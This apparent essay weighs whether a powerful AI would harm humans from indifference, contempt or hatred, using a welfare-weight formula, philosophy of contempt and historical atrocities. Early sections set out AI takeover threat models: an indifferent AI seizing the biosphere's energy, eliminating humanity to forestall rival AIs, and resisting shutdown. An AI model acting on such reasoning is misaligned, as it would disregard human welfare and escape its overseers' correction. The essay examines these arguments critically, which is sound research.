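# Indifference and contempt as reasons a powerful AI might harm humans

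## The claim that "the AI does not hate you"

A powerful AI could harm people because it wanted them to suffer, because it looked down on them, or because it was indifferent to them and gave their welfare no weight in its decisions. Many writers who worry about AI catastrophe expect indifference, and they tend to express the point with a sentence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008): "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." Tom Chivers later used the opening words as the title of a book about Yudkowsky's circle. In *Book Review*, his review of the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that unless its makers take extreme care over its values, a superhuman AI might wipe people out as a by-product of pursuing whatever it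 does value, more or less as people wiped out the woolly mammoth and the moa.

### The machine that turns on its makers

Yudkowsky was arguing against the familiar fictional image of a computer that comes to loathe humanity. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) traced this image to people's habit of predicting other minds by putting themselves in the other's place, which worked well enough while every powerful intelligence their ancestors met was human. His example is Agent Smith, the program in the film *The Matrix*, who stays cool until he vents his disgust with humanity, and then shows the facial expression that humans everywhere use for disgust.

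People picture a machine as a person even when they know better. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly said that God could be in many places at once but then retold stories as though God were in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer with sensors over the whole earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. The experiment doesn't show what any particular AI is like. On that question, Yudkowsky relies on a separate claim that the range of possible minds is enormous and human minds are a tiny part of it.

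He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, still hold this view and reject other arguments that would support their case. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, since an intelligent machine need not have the circuitry behind human vengefulness. They also reject the opposite picture, of AI as a runaway lawn mower that flattens humanity without noticing, because an AI good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant. They fear that it "won't care what we want, not that it won't know".

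### Goals, means and training

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake; it wants everything else as a means to its final goals. "Wants" here doesn't imply feeling. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, found winning moves without any passion for chess or wish to prove itself. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers, or humanity, would want it to have.

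*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) contains a small theorem on how much a system's goal can differ from the intended one before it matters. Suppose the system's goal scores every available plan within ε of the score the intended goal would give. The plan the system ranks highest then falls at most 2ε short of the best plan, as scored by the intended goal, because the system's goal can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε. A goal that is slightly wrong everywhere therefore does only slight damage, at least by the theorem's measure. The danger is an error that is small on the plans people have tested but large on the plans a strong optimizer finds.

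An AI may seek resources as a means to its final goal. The stock example is an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It has no quarrel with anyone, but metal, energy, computers and money all help it make more. An AI with a different goal, such as proving theorems, would find nearly the same resources useful. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky said that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for the paperclip maker.

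Sienicki and Sienicki state the same idea more carefully. V(π) is the expected value of a plan π, judged by the AI's own criterion from its current position. Acquiring a resource is worthwhile when V(acquire) > V(abstain), with all drawbacks included. If extra resources only add options and leave every old option open at its old value, the best attainable V cannot go down, though it may not go up. Real acquisition also takes time, uses other resources and provokes other people. Resources are therefore useful for many goals in many settings, but it doesn't follow that every capable AI will hoard them.

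Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its final goal into it line by line. They first train a language model on a huge body of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how a text continues. The model can then continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Further training, on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, steers it towards one character, called its persona, which is usually a helpful assistant.

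### The argument in premises

With these terms the saying unpacks into three premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI gives the welfare of humans no weight.
2. Humans use resources that would serve the AI's goal, or consist of them, or might interfere with its plans.
3. The AI is strong enough to take what it wants, at a cost below the gain.
4. So the AI harms humans, and does it without malice.

Let g be what an action adds to the AI's goal, c what the AI gives up by taking it, h the harm to people, and w the weight the AI gives to that harm. The AI acts when g − c > w × h. If the AI is indifferent to the harm, w is zero, and it acts whenever g is greater than c, however small the gain and however large the harm.

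Most people who hear this claim ask why such an AI wouldn't leave humanity alone. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* collects the standard answers. One is that the biosphere is full of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. Soares estimates, from memory and without rechecking, that burning a square metre of it yields perhaps ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight gives in a day. That early boost would let an expanding AI reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands.

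Soares argues that an AI could take the biosphere's energy even though there is far more elsewhere, because it does not have to choose between the biosphere and the asteroids. Taking both makes sense provided the energy in the biosphere exceeds the energy spent getting at it, which is the inequality above with w at zero. The AI could also kill people without needing their bodies. If it encloses the sun in collectors to capture the power, the Earth freezes.

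His other main reason is that humans might interfere. People who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a serious rival even if people themselves are not. Soares thinks that taking humanity apart would be easier than watching it forever. A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that assigning several superintelligent guards to every living person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. This is some reason to doubt that an AI would kill people as a precaution, but it does not help much if the AI really gives humans zero weight. Guarding people and keeping them alive both use resources, and an indifferent AI would spend those resources only if killing people took more.

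People keep cows alive because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful. After the car arrived, most of the horse population disappeared, and Soares attributes the survival of the rest to people who like horses. An AI that could rearrange human atoms into a better trading partner would have no more use for the humans. Soares made the general argument on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

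Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to the post in the comments. He guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by about a month. He thinks humans are more likely to die from a climate wrecked by rapid industrial growth than from an AI surrounding the sun with solar collectors. He considers a war among AI systems likelier still, because a lead of a few days could decide who gets most of the resources and no side could take the time to be careful. None of these scenarios involves hatred either. Soares answered that he had only meant to show what follows if the AI is utterly indifferent, and that the indifference needs its own argument. The post therefore defends the step from the premises to the conclusion, but relies on other work to support the first premise,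 that the AI is indifferent.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a more recent and more modest version of the case. They call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because even without a hostile machine, dangerous behaviour can come from a badly specified objective, training that carries over in unexpected ways, a harmful user or reckless institutions. An AI could resist being switched off without hating the person trying to do it. But they insist that finding an incentive in an idealized model does not show that a trained system will act on it, let alone succeed. They also treat extinction as a further claim that needs its own argument, because people live across the planet in very different conditions, and anyone who predicts that they will all die has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would each fail. The third premise of the numbered argument needs this defence, but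 it is assumed without argument in popular versions of the saying.

### From "no malice" to "no danger"

Some well-known scientists accept that an AI would have no malice and take comfort in that. The psychologist Steven Pinker did so in his answer to the website Edge's annual question, collected in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He wrote that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" and questioned why a machine would want to depose its masters. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, also quotes him as saying that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate or to kill the innocent.

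Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired the survival instinct that gives rise to the impulse to dominate. LeCun later told the Financial Times that "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", and added that the two are not linked even in humans (quoted in Belshaw, *AI, domination, and moral character*).

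Pinker holds that goals are extraneous to intelligence, and Yudkowsky's list of theses in the exchange with Caplan begins with nearly the same claim, that intelligence can serve any compact goal. If that is right, intelligence alone gives an AI no wish to dominate people or to look after them. The numbered argument doesn't rely on a drive to dominate, so showing that an AI would lack one doesn't affect any of its premises. LeCun's point about survival has the same problem, since staying switched on may help a system finish a task even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. Sienicki and Sienicki note that it may not help if the task is complete, if another system can take over, or if the system's criterion favours accepting an authorized shutdown. Whether a system has a reason to stay on therefore depends on its goals and controls, not on whether it evolved.

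Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained, a little unfairly, that Pinker had argued about this for years without showing any acquaintance with instrumental convergence. His 2015 answer does address the worry that an AI might commandeer energy with no regard for human safety. He replied that progress was "hype-defyingly slow" and would leave plenty of time to build in safeguards. That forecast now looks poor, and Sienicki and Sienicki can already point to systems that take research from idea to manuscript inside a supplied environment. But his appeal to safeguards is still a real argument, because he is disputing that the AI would have the power to take what it wants.

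In a later passage, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls a machine that turned people into paperclips "artificially stupid" and unlike anything a sophisticated society would invent and put in charge. That is a fair objection to a literal paperclip maker. But the AI could have a hundred sensible goals and still fit the premises, so long as human welfare is not among them.

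The philosopher Maarten Boudry raises a more basic doubt in *What Does AI Want?*. He thinks the word "goal" is misleading because evolved creatures have fixed drives and a sense of self, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. The argument does not apply to any system he is right about, and Sienicki and Sienicki likewise limit theirs to systems whose behaviour can be usefully explained by an objective. Whether developers will build AIs that pursue long-range objectives depends on engineering and commerce, and the demand for machines that get things done without supervision gives some reason to expect that they will.

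Two other objections dispute the first premise, that the AI neither cares about people nor hates them. An AI trained on human writing may care about people a little, which might be enough for it to spare them if it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Or it may have learned spite from the same writing and be hostile to them.

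## How indifference, contempt and hatred differ

An agent's attitude towards people shows in what it would give up to help or harm them. A caring agent will give up some of what it wants so that others are better off. An indifferent agent will give up nothing to help or harm them. A hostile agent will give up something to make others worse off, and hatred is the emotional form that hostility takes in humans. These definitions apply to a machine whether or not it feels anything, because they depend on its choices.

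Contempt is harder to classify than indifference or hatred because a contemptuous person's judgement that others are of low standing doesn't alone determine how he will treat them. He may ignore them or go to some trouble to humiliate them.

### Putting a price on welfare

The inequality in the last section compared one harmful action with leaving people alone. Comparing several plans takes a score for each:

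U = G + wH

Here G is progress on the agent's own goal, H is the change in human welfare (negative when people lose) and w is the welfare weight. The agent picks the plan with the highest U. An agent with w = 0.02 would give up at most 0.02 units of progress on its goal to prevent the loss of one unit of human welfare.

Suppose an agent wants to build on land where people live. It can clear the land and drive them off (option A), build around them with a slightly worse result (option B), or clear the land and also torment them, which slows construction (option C).

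| Option | G | H | U if w = 0 | U if w = 0.02 | U if w = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear the land | 100 | −100 | 100 | 98 | 102 |
| B: build around the people | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| C: clear it and torment them | 98 | −300 | 98 | 92 | 104 |

The indifferent agent picks A, the caring agent picks B and the hostile agent picks C. A beats B when 100 − 100w > 99, which means w < 0.01. The threshold is 0.01 because building around the people (B) gives up 1 unit of the goal to save 100 units of welfare. A beats C when 100 − 100w > 98 − 300w, which means w > −0.01. Tormenting the people (C) gives up 2 units of the goal to add 200 units of suffering, which is again 0.01 units of the goal per unit of suffering.

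Any agent with a weight between −0.01 and 0.01 therefore picks A. An agent that mildly likes people (w = 0.005) and one that mildly dislikes them (w = −0.005) both clear the land. Someone who saw the agent clear the land without tormenting anyone could conclude that its weight was small, but not that it was zero.

The weight needed to save the people depends on how much the agent must give up to build around them. If it had to give up only 0.1 units, a weight just above 0.001 would save them. If it had to give up nothing, any positive weight would save them, while an indifferent agent would have no reason to prefer either plan. So it matters a good deal whether an AI's weight is exactly zero or just tiny, particularly if Christiano is right that killing humanity would gain an AI no more than a billionth of its eventual resources.

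The size of w depends on the units used. If welfare is counted in units a tenth of the size, the same agent's w is a tenth as large, though its behavior is unchanged. If G were the agent's own welfare, in the same units as H, then w = 1 would mean that it counted others equally with itself. An agent that counts paperclips has no such natural common unit, so only its choices determine w.

### What contempt is

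In *Contempt as a Moral Attitude* (2003), the philosopher Michelle Mason takes her main example from Jean-Luc Godard's film *Le mépris*. Camille comes to despise her husband Paul, a playwright, because she believes he is letting a film producer pursue her for the sake of a job. She shuns him and refuses to explain why. On Mason's account, Camille sees Paul as low in worth as a person, by an ideal she endorses whether or not she lives up to it herself, and she avoids him because his company pains her.

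Someone who feels contempt for a person need not want to hurt them. Mason points to protesters who despise abusive police officers and express it through civil disobedience instead of violence. She also says that resentment is about something a person did, such as a roommate leaving the flat in a mess, while contempt is about the whole person. Someone who mutters "that slob" has probably moved on to contempt. The dictionary definition that Mason cites includes treating someone as worthless, but she doubts that contempt has to go that far, since seeing them as having comparatively low worth is enough. In the formula, that suggests a reduced weight, not necessarily a weight of zero.

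Macalester Bell builds on this account in her book *Hard Feelings* (2013). She identifies four features of contempt: it is directed at a whole person or group, it presents the target as low in status, it involves a comparison with oneself, and it leads to withdrawal. *Hard Feelings* describes the target as someone "falling below the contemnor's personal baseline". Hatred does not require such a comparison, since people can hate their equals or superiors. Bell also thinks hatred moves people to engage with its target rather than withdraw.

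She also distinguishes active contempt, in which the target seems threatening, from passive contempt, in which the target is almost beneath notice. Passive contempt is very close to indifference, and the two can look the same from outside. Mason reads Nietzsche as thinking that the strong would not feel contempt at all, because they do not take other people seriously enough. But someone who feels passive contempt for others has still ranked them, which indifference does not require. A farmer can drain a pond without comparing himself with the newts in it. The paperclip maker of the last section is like the farmer, and it would feel contempt only if it also had a standard by which it measured both itself and people.

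The psychologists Agneta Fischer and Ira Roseman ran three studies on how contempt differs from anger, published in 2007 as *Beat Them or Ban Them*. Angry people tended to attack in the short term and reconcile later, while contemptuous people tended to reject and exclude the other person in both the short and long term. Contempt could develop on top of earlier anger. It was more likely when people were not close to the other person, felt they had little control over his behaviour, and attributed it to his character. One reading is that contemptuous people have given up hope that the other person will change, while angry people have not.

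*Rejecting the Unworthy* (Roseman, 2018) says that contempt disposes people to look down on others, speak of them disrespectfully and treat them as unworthy. None of these requires physical harm, though treating people as unworthy could easily include it. There is less evidence on hatred. According to the review *Why We Hate* (2019), most empirical studies that classify emotions by how people appraise a situation include anger or contempt but leave out hate. The claim that people engage with those they hate but withdraw from those they hold in contempt therefore rests more on philosophers' descriptions than on experiments.

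### Contempt as a discount and as a wish to demean

Contempt can enter the formula in two ways. The first is as a discount that shrinks a positive weight. Suppose an agent would normally give people a weight of 0.02, but thinks so little of the inhabitants of this land that it counts their losses at 30 per cent of that, which lowers the weight to 0.006. Option A now scores 99.4, B scores 99 and C scores 96.2, so the agent clears the land, as the indifferent agent does, even though it still gives the inhabitants' losses some weight.

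Humans would be better off with an agent that gives their welfare a weight of 0.006 than with an indifferent one if sparing them required the agent to give up less of its goal. The first agent will give up anything less than 0.6 units of its goal to save humans 100 units of welfare, while the indifferent agent will give up nothing.

When contempt is a wish to demean someone, it acts like a negative weight. Mason cites Kant's warning that contempt can lead to "disgraceful punishments that dishonor humanity itself", such as having a man torn apart by dogs or cutting off his nose and ears. Someone who gives something up for such a display, and gains nothing else from it, chooses as a hostile agent would, so he picks C if his effective weight is −0.02.

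Wanting to humiliate people differs somewhat from hostility. A person who humiliates others wants them to be degraded and to know it, and their pain may matter to him only as proof of this. He might be satisfied if he could degrade them without hurting them, but a hater would not be. Humiliation nearly always hurts, though, so the two will usually do the same thing.

Bell thinks contempt need not lower the weight at all, though this is disputed. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall between the respect people earn by merit and the respect everyone is owed as a human being. She argues that contempt removes respect for merit, but that a contemptuous person may still acknowledge the moral and legal rights of those he despises. The reviewer of *Hard Feelings* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is less sure. The reviewer thinks that pure contempt, with no anger or blame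 mixed in, dehumanizes its targets because the contemptuous person sees nothing of value in them, whereas blame at least treats them as responsible agents.

Bell's example of contempt at its best is Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, whose scornful refusal of Mr Darcy's proposal leads him to mend his ways. Her contempt is not cruel, but Darcy is protected by her conscience. An agent that felt contempt and had no such commitment would have nothing to stop it from disregarding a person's interests entirely.

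### Ferocious and callous cruelty

The sociologist Randall Collins (1974), in *Three faces of cruelty*, sorted cruelty by the kind of society that produces it. Ferocious cruelty was once part of public ceremony. Callous cruelty is harm done routinely and without passion. Ascetic cruelty begins with people denying themselves, and they come to deny others too. Collins argued that modern societies had stopped encouraging ferocity but faced a growing danger from callousness, because efficient weapons had made its results worse and hidden them from view.

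Ferocious cruelty resembles hatred, and callousness resembles indifference. Indifference looks milder but can do more damage, because an indifferent agent sets no limit on the harm it will accept for a small gain. If its project is large enough, it can hurt people more than deliberate torment would.

Ferocious cruelty does not always come from a wish for suffering, however. Collins returned to the subject in 2013, and *Micro and Macro Sociological Causes of Violent Atrocities* describes how a crowd renews its solidarity by tormenting a helpless enemy. Such groups are strongly loyal to their own members and have no moral sympathy for outsiders. If the crowd wants solidarity, the benefit belongs in G, and C might win even with w at zero. Collins also considers the view that rulers staged gruesome executions because they could catch few rebels and had to make the most of those they caught. He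 finds some truth in this but thinks it neglects a morality under which people celebrated cruelty to the right victims. A single act of torment is compatible with a negative weight, a wish for solidarity and a policy of terror.

### Telling the attitudes apart

To separate them, an observer would have to change the agent's circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes too.

The most direct test for hostility is whether an agent will give up some G to harm people when the harm brings no other benefit, such as impressing an audience or frightening a future opponent. An agent with a weight of −0.005 picks A over C given the amounts in the table, but would pick C if tormenting people reduced G by only half a unit. An agent that refuses to give up a particular amount of G may therefore still be mildly hostile, whereas an indifferent agent would refuse to give up any amount.

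The corresponding test for care is whether an agent will give something up to avoid harming people. The test begins with a large sacrifice and steadily reduces it. In the land example, an agent with a weight of 0.02 will give up any amount below 2 units, one that discounts the weight to 0.006 will give up any amount below 0.6, and an indifferent agent will give up nothing. But an agent may also spare people because it fears punishment or wants a good reputation. The test would be better with a weak victim and complete secrecy, but these are hard to arrange for an agent clever enough to suspect that somebody is watching.

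When victims who have been resisting surrender, the attacker's response can help reveal its motive. An agent that attacked them only to overcome their resistance has no reason to continue, though it will still take the land if it wants it. An angry person may accept an apology, as Fischer and Roseman's studies suggest, since angry people in them attacked and later reconciled. Someone who wanted to see the victims humbled has succeeded, and may stop or may enjoy it enough to continue. For someone who hates the victims, their surrender mainly makes them easier to hurt.

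Finally, suppose the people on the land can work for the agent, so that building around them raises G to 103. The indifferent agent switches from A to B, because 103 is more than 100. So does the agent with the discounted weight. The hostile agent with a weight of −0.02 still prefers C, which scores 104, even though it achieves 5 units less of its goal that way. With a weight of −0.01 it would choose B, since C would score only 101. Usefulness protects people from indifference and mild hostility only while it lasts, and it gives an indifferent agent no reason to treat them better than their work requires.

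### The official and the master

All of these tests fail in some cases. An official who signs orders without asking whom they affect behaves as though his weight were zero, but he may simply believe that H is zero. If his weight is 0.02 but he supposes that nobody lives on the land, he scores Option A at 100 and picks it with a clear conscience.

Collins thinks that bureaucracies regularly harm people through indifference. Orders pass down long chains, and the people who make a rule often cannot see how it affects the people at the bottom. He cites economic sanctions, which governments use as a mild alternative to war although they mainly hurt the poorest people. An organization can therefore act with complete indifference even though most of its members would give up something to prevent the harm.

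The obvious way to test whether the official is indifferent is to tell him the figures on the victims. If he then changes the order, he was ignorant of the harm, not indifferent to it. If he takes pains not to find out, he is probably not indifferent either, because avoiding the figures suggests he suspects he would care. If he gave the victims no weight, the figures could not change his choice, and he would have no need to avoid them unless he feared that someone would later hold him responsible for what he knew.

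This kind of ignorance is a poor model for a powerful AI if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such a system would understand what people want but not care. It may be a better model for a narrow system that handles one step of a long process and has no information about the people the process affects.

The master who despises people he needs presents the opposite difficulty. He lives off their work, so he cannot withdraw from them in the way Bell's account of contempt would suggest. He feeds and houses them, which looks like care, and punishes them, which looks like hostility but may be a way of getting more work out of them. Because the value of their labour is part of his G, we can't tell from his conduct what weight he gives their welfare.

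A master's contempt for his workers shows when he mistreats them in ways that don't get him more labour. He may make obedient workers kneel or keep them standing in the rain, even at a small loss to himself. His contempt would be easier to see if a machine could do their work. If it meant only that he gave their interests less weight, he would send them away, or pay a little to settle them elsewhere. If he wanted to demean them, he might keep a few, because contempt as Bell describes it involves a comparison, and a man whose pride depends on that comparison needs somebody to look down on.

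### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out duties. With w = 0.02, the caring agent builds around the people when A brings in 100 units. If A brought in 200, it would score 198 against 99 for B, and the same agent would clear the land. A person who thinks it wrong to drive people from their homes might refuse however much A brought in, and no finite weight describes her. An agent with no concern for welfare could also follow a strict rule against taking inhabited land, and the inhabitants would be safe for as long as it kept the rule. Bell's distinction between kinds of respect plays a similar role in human life, where a man may despise his neighbour, wish him no good, and still not think of robbing him.

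H also combines everyone into a single total, so a hundred people who each lose 1 unit count the same as one person who loses 100. But an agent may care how a loss is distributed, or may care about some people and despise others. Giving each group its own weight would solve only the second problem.

The official's case shows that noticing a harm is different from giving it weight, since people weigh only the harms they notice. Contempt, especially passive contempt, may do more to keep a person from looking at others' losses than to make him give those losses less weight. Someone who hoped to change his conduct would need to know which was happening, because showing him the victims could help if he had overlooked them but would do nothing if he had looked and did not care.

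The formula also treats w as fixed, but how an agent treats people can change how it sees them. Collins describes a sequence in which officials move a population without enough food, water or shelter, perhaps with no intention of killing anyone. The captives become sick and dirty. Their guards, who see them only in that state, feel disgust instead of sympathy, come to regard them as less than human, and begin to torment them for its own sake, without being ordered to. The officials' indifference has then led to contempt among the guards.

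## Historical cases of harm with and without contempt

When a strong group harms a weak one, historians usually find both contempt and a power gap, meaning a difference in strength so large that the weaker side cannot punish the stronger. Because the two tend to occur together, a single atrocity rarely shows which one caused the harm, and comparisons are more informative. If an army holds two groups of helpless prisoners and despises only one, and that group dies while the other mostly survives, helplessness cannot explain the different outcomes, though some difference other than contempt might.

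### Soviet and Western prisoners in German hands

Germany held two such groups during the Second World War. It captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers, of whom 3.3 million died, according to *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*, an article in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia. Of 231,000 British and American prisoners, about 8,300 died. Two articles on the military history blog Weapons and Warfare give slightly different estimates. One puts Soviet deaths at about three million, and the other gives a death rate of 3.5 to 5.1 per cent for British and American prisoners.

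| Prisoners | Number held | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, held by Germany | 5.7 million | 3 to 3.3 million | 53 to 57% |
| British and American, held by Germany | 231,000 | about 8,300 | 3.5 to 5.1% |
| German and Austrian, held by the Soviet Union | up to 3 million | about 1.1 million | about a third |

On these figures, a Soviet prisoner was ten to sixteen times as likely to die as a British or American one. Nazi ideology ranked Slavs as subhuman and the British and Americans as racial equals of the Germans. It also linked Soviet soldiers to an imagined Jewish conspiracy. German officials had a legal excuse as well, because the Soviet Union had not signed the Geneva Convention on prisoners, but the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes the deaths as deliberate policy.

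Other things differed besides contempt, however. German planners remembered how the British blockade had starved Germany in the First World War, and they wanted Soviet food. *Soviet POWs*, a draft article by the Wikipedia editor Buidhe, reports that the planners expected their plan to kill about 30 million people, mostly Russians. The army did not have enough troops to cut off whole regions, and people in besieged cities fled or bought food on the black market. The Germans had more complete power over prisoners than over anyone else in the occupied territories. Prisoners could neither flee nor buy food, so they died at a higher rate.

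The food shortage explains why somebody was going to starve, but not why Germany chose Soviet prisoners. Germany captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in the first half-year of the invasion, according to *Soviet prisoners of war*, a page from nsdoku, the Nazi documentation centre in Munich. Their number may be part of the reason, because feeding them would have taken far more grain than feeding a couple of hundred thousand Western prisoners. But Germany made little attempt to feed them, and two million died within months. The newsletter World War II Today points out that in late 1941 more Soviet prisoners died each day than British and American prisoners did in the whole war.

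Treatment improved somewhat once Germany wanted the prisoners' labour. From December 1941 the authorities tried to lower the death rate, but their measures had little effect until the following spring, and more than a million prisoners died afterwards while working for Germany. An indifferent captor who was short of labour would also have started to feed them, and probably sooner, since the prisoners who starved in the autumn could have worked in the spring. The German leadership expected a quick victory and may have misjudged how many workers it would need, but men who regarded the prisoners as vermin had less reason to check that estimate.

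Germany also had more to lose by mistreating Western prisoners, because Britain held German ones. After the Dieppe raid of 1942, the Germans shackled more than 1,000 Canadians, and the British and Canadians chained German prisoners in return, as Weapons and Warfare recounts. Both sides eventually stopped. The Soviet Union held few Germans in 1941 and could not retaliate in the same way. So the gap between 57 per cent and 4 per cent is an upper limit on the effect of contempt, because fear of retaliation explains some unknown part of the gap.

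The deaths of German prisoners in Soviet captivity suggest how many prisoners can die without a doctrine that they are subhuman. Tufts University's *Soviet Union*, a page from a project on mass atrocities, reports that 1.1 million died, and that historians reject the official Soviet figure of 350,000 to 400,000 as far too low. Soviet guards had many reasons to hate the invaders, and many Soviet citizens were starving too. Anger and scarcity were enough to kill about a third of the prisoners. In German camps, where racial contempt was state policy, more than half died.

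### The American war in the Pacific

In *War Without Mercy* (1986), the historian John Dower argued that racial contempt made the Pacific war more savage on both sides. American cartoonists and officials usually distinguished good Germans from Nazis, but they portrayed the Japanese as a mass of apes, insects or vermin. Some American servicemen collected the skulls and teeth of Japanese dead. Dower observes that the American public would have been outraged if they had done this to Germans or Italians. The trophies had no military use, so they are fairly direct evidence of a wish to demean.

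It is harder to say why American troops took so few prisoners. The Japanese army trained its soldiers never to surrender, and some pretended to surrender to kill the men who came to disarm them. American troops also knew that Japan treated its prisoners terribly. Dower cites figures from the Tokyo war crimes trial showing that 27 per cent of American and British prisoners died in Japanese hands, against 4 per cent of those held by Germany and Italy. A marine who shot a man with his hands up may have despised him, wanted revenge or feared a hidden grenade. Comparing the Pacific with Europe holds the American forces roughly constant, but the enemies differed in conduct as well as race.

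Dower thought reprisal and racial contempt reinforced each other rather than being competing explanations. Each atrocity made it easier to believe that the enemy was bestial, and men who believed this found the next atrocity easier to commit. If so, no one can divide the deaths neatly between the two causes.

The bombing of Japan is weaker evidence that contempt leads to harm. American aircraft burned much of Tokyo in one night in March 1945 and killed perhaps 100,000 people, but Allied bombers had already started firestorms in the German cities of Hamburg and Dresden. Contempt may have kept some people from objecting to the burning of Japanese cities, but so did the poor results of precision bombing through cloud and high winds, and the fear of heavy casualties in an invasion.

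After Japan surrendered, the power gap between it and the United States was wider than ever, but the killing stopped. Dower describes how quickly the Japanese went from being depicted as apes in wartime cartoons to being seen as backward pupils for Americans to teach. Americans still looked down on the Japanese, but they no longer had a battle to win or comrades to avenge, and they wanted a working country to occupy. If contempt alone had driven the wartime killing, the occupation should have been much worse.

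### Profit and racism in the Atlantic slave trade

The Atlantic slave trade was a business that lasted about four centuries. An essay in The New York Review of Books estimates that traders shipped 12 to 15 million Africans from their continent, and that millions more died in wars and raids for captives or on the way to the coast. The participants included Arabs, scores of African ethnic groups, most of the seafaring peoples of western Europe, and thousands of formerly enslaved black people in the Americas. Such varied participants are unlikely to have shared one hatred or one theory of race.

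In *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari treats the Atlantic slave trade as a case of indifference. Europeans bought shares in slaving companies for the return and seldom thought about the captives. *Animal Industry* (2013), an account of Harari's lectures by the blogger Capitalist Imperialist Pig, also says that people created slavery for profit, not out of malice. Harari compares the trade to factory farming, which causes great suffering although the people who buy the meat have nothing against the animals.

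This seems right about the shareholders. It is less convincing about the people who branded, sold and whipped the captives, since they could not avoid looking at them. Much of what they did was instrumental, because planters used fear to make unwilling people work. But planters and overseers also degraded people who were already obeying, which a wish for profit does not explain.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams traced the contempt to slavery itself, arguing that "racism was the consequence of slavery". Planters in the Americas had first tried to get labour from the native population and from European servants and convicts. He thought they turned to Africans because African labour was cheaper and more plentiful. The historian Ochonu, quoted in Spodek's *More on Eric Williams's “Slavery was not born of racism”*, says that specialists now take the thesis as axiomatic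 and that Edmund Morgan's *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975) strengthened it. Morgan studied Virginia, where poor whites and slaves had sometimes rebelled together and lawmakers afterwards gave even the poorest white man a standing above every black person.

Exploitation can breed contempt for the people exploited. A planter profits from enslaving people, but under his religion and his laws he owes human beings something. He can give up the profit, live with the contradiction, or decide that he owes these particular people less. The last choice requires no sacrifice from him, and his neighbours have the same reason to make it, so they listen readily to preachers, doctors and lawyers who argue for it. The laws then bar slaves from reading, testifying in court or marrying as they choose, and their resulting condition looks like proof that they were inferior from the start. Children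 grow up accepting the ranking as fact. They can believe it without owning a slave, so the belief can outlast slavery.

Harari describes much the same circle. He writes that Europeans chose Africa as a source of slaves for accidental reasons: it was close, it already had slave markets, and many Africans had some resistance to the malaria and yellow fever that killed European workers. In his account, the theories of African inferiority came afterwards.

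In the last section's formula, the planter starts by giving the welfare of the people he enslaves a small positive weight, then persuades himself to lower it. Someone who gave their welfare no weight would have no concern to argue away. The large amount of writing in defence of slavery is therefore some evidence that slaveholders, or the public whose support they needed, were not wholly indifferent. An AI that gave human welfare no weight would not develop contempt in this way, unless it had to justify itself to someone who did care.

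Several historians think Williams put the order too simply. Winthrop Jordan, in *White over Black* (1968), found English writers linking black skin with sin and savagery before the English owned many slaves. James Sweet traced similar attitudes to medieval Spain and Portugal, where both Muslims and Christians ranked black slaves below white ones. David Eltis calculated that European states could have shipped their own convicts, vagrants and prisoners of war into lifelong slavery for less than it cost to buy captives in Africa, so profit alone would have led to European slaves on the plantations. The states did transport many such people, but for fixed terms, and they did not enslave their children.

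A defender of Williams could reply that poor Europeans were more dangerous to enslave because they had relatives at home, had some legal rights, and often rioted. If so, the difference in power decided who was enslaved, rather than any special regard for fellow Europeans. Eltis's argument still counts against the strong version of the thesis, that Europeans had no relevant prejudice until slavery produced it. A weaker version is more plausible, in which Europeans began with a loose prejudice that helped determine whom they enslaved, and two centuries of profitable slavery turned it into a doctrine supported by laws and literature.

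### The Herero and Nama genocide

In January 1904 the Herero rose against German colonists who were taking their land and cattle in South West Africa, now Namibia. General Lothar von Trotha defeated them in August and drove the survivors into the desert, where his troops held the waterholes. In October he ordered his men to shoot any Herero man found inside the colony and to drive away the women and children. Berlin cancelled the order in December. The army then sent the surviving Herero, and later the Nama, who had joined the revolt, to camps and forced labour, where thousands more died. By common estimates, around 80 per cent of the Herero (60,000 people) and about half or more of the Nama (10,000 people) died. These figures are uncertain because nobody had counted either people properly before the war.

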